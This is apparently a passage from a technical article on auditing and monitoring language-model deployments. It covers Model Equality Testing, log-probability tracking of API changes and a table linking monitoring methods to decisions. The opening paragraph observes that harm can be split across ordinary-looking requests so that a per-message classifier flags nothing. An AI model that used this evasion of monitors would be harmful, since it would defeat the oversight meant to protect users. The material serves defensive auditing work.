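A steady number of refusals is weak evidence that usage is safe, because harm can be spread over requests that each look ordinary, and a per-message classifier may have nothing to flag. Conversely, a single dangerous request hardly changes any aggregate figure, so a stable usage pattern is no reason to let that request through. These conclusions follow from the statistics and don't show how often either failure happens.

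Both methods watch what users send. They may reveal nothing if the model that answers has changed.

### Is the API still serving the same model?

Many companies use a language model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a provider and receive answers. The provider may compress the model to save money, alter it or replace it without telling customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a batch test to check whether this has happened.

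The auditor chooses a fixed set of prompts and collects answers from two sources. One is the API, and the other is a reference, such as the published model running on the auditor's own computers or the same API at an earlier date. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the null hypothesis is

π(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = π(*x*) Q(*y* | *x*),

where π is the distribution of prompts, P is the reference model and Q is the API. Because the auditor controls the prompts, changes among real users can't cause an alarm.

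The test uses MMD and measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). For example, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" match in two of three positions. If answers from the same source match more than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ.

This measure depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can't detect a change that preserves those frequencies but combines the tokens differently. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the measure needs few samples. Counting exact matches between whole answers would reveal any difference given enough samples, but a small sample of long answers may contain no matches.

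The simulations used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median power was 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the output. The test was much weaker against the mildest compression, which stores the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. It also detected small amounts of additional training more than half the time, even when the training used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

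Gao and colleagues then tested 31 API endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version as genuine, so a test counted against an endpoint only if its answers differed from both at the 1% level. They ran ten tests per set of prompts, and an endpoint failed if at least five counted against it. After a further correction for using three sets of prompts, 11 endpoints failed. The most expensive single audit cost less than a dollar.

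The strict rule makes a false accusation unlikely, but it also lets subtle changes pass. If one test detects a change 30% of the time and the ten tests are independent, at least half of them will detect it only 15% of the time. Together AI had disclosed that it used compression, yet its endpoints passed every test. Those endpoints may not have been compressed, or the test may have missed the difference. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The researchers state that he did this work in his role at Stanford, and that no provider saw the results before publication.)

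A failed test doesn't show that the API gives worse answers. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy. But some deviations were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

For safety monitoring, an alarm is a reason to repeat any evaluations the customer ran on the old model, but it can't serve as a filter because it doesn't show which answers are dangerous. A pass also doesn't show that every answer is safe. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. On two benchmarks, one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones. The researchers warn that a pass should not count as certification, because the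 test covers only the samples it examines.

Regular checks need cheaper methods. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that uses the probabilities an API reports for a single token. Over more than four months, the researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They had no independent record of changes to compare these with. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

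In a controlled comparison by the same researchers, their test had an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Unlike the AUROC in a typical detector benchmark, this one measures how well a test detects a changed model, because each score comes from a whole test rather than one input. But the method needs an API that reveals probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that requirement by searching for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model can strongly alter the answers. Its reported accuracy is comparable to that of methods that use probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method that uses only the answers. Such sensitive prompts will also reveal many harmless changes, so an alarm would still need a follow-up.

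### Matching the method to the decision

In the table, α is the false alarm rate that the operator chooses. The guarantees hold only if the normal data represent normal conditions and the inputs, or the groups they come in, are exchangeable. Where waiting for labels could lead to deaths, an operator may withdraw a system as a precaution after a batch alarm alone, even though the alarm does not prove that the model is failing.

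| Decision | Method | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop this input | Per-input detector, plus fixed limits on known conditions | At least 1/α − 1 normal inputs that the model has not seen, and more for a dependable threshold | On average, the detector flags at most a share α of normal inputs. It may miss any number of outliers. |
| Investigate | Batch test or betting monitor; for an outside API, Model Equality Testing | A reference set and enough new inputs, or answers to fixed prompts, to reveal the smallest change that matters | The probability of a false alarm is at most α per batch, or over the monitor's whole life with suitable betting. An alarm doesn't establish harm. |
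| Retrain | Batch test to look for the cause, then a comparison of the old and new models on labeled data | Recent labeled inputs, with some kept out of training | The held-out labels give a confidence limit on the new model's error for similar inputs, but not after a further shift. |
| Withdraw the system | Risk monitor that uses labels | Labeled reference data and a representative sample of labeled new inputs | If the risk stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. |
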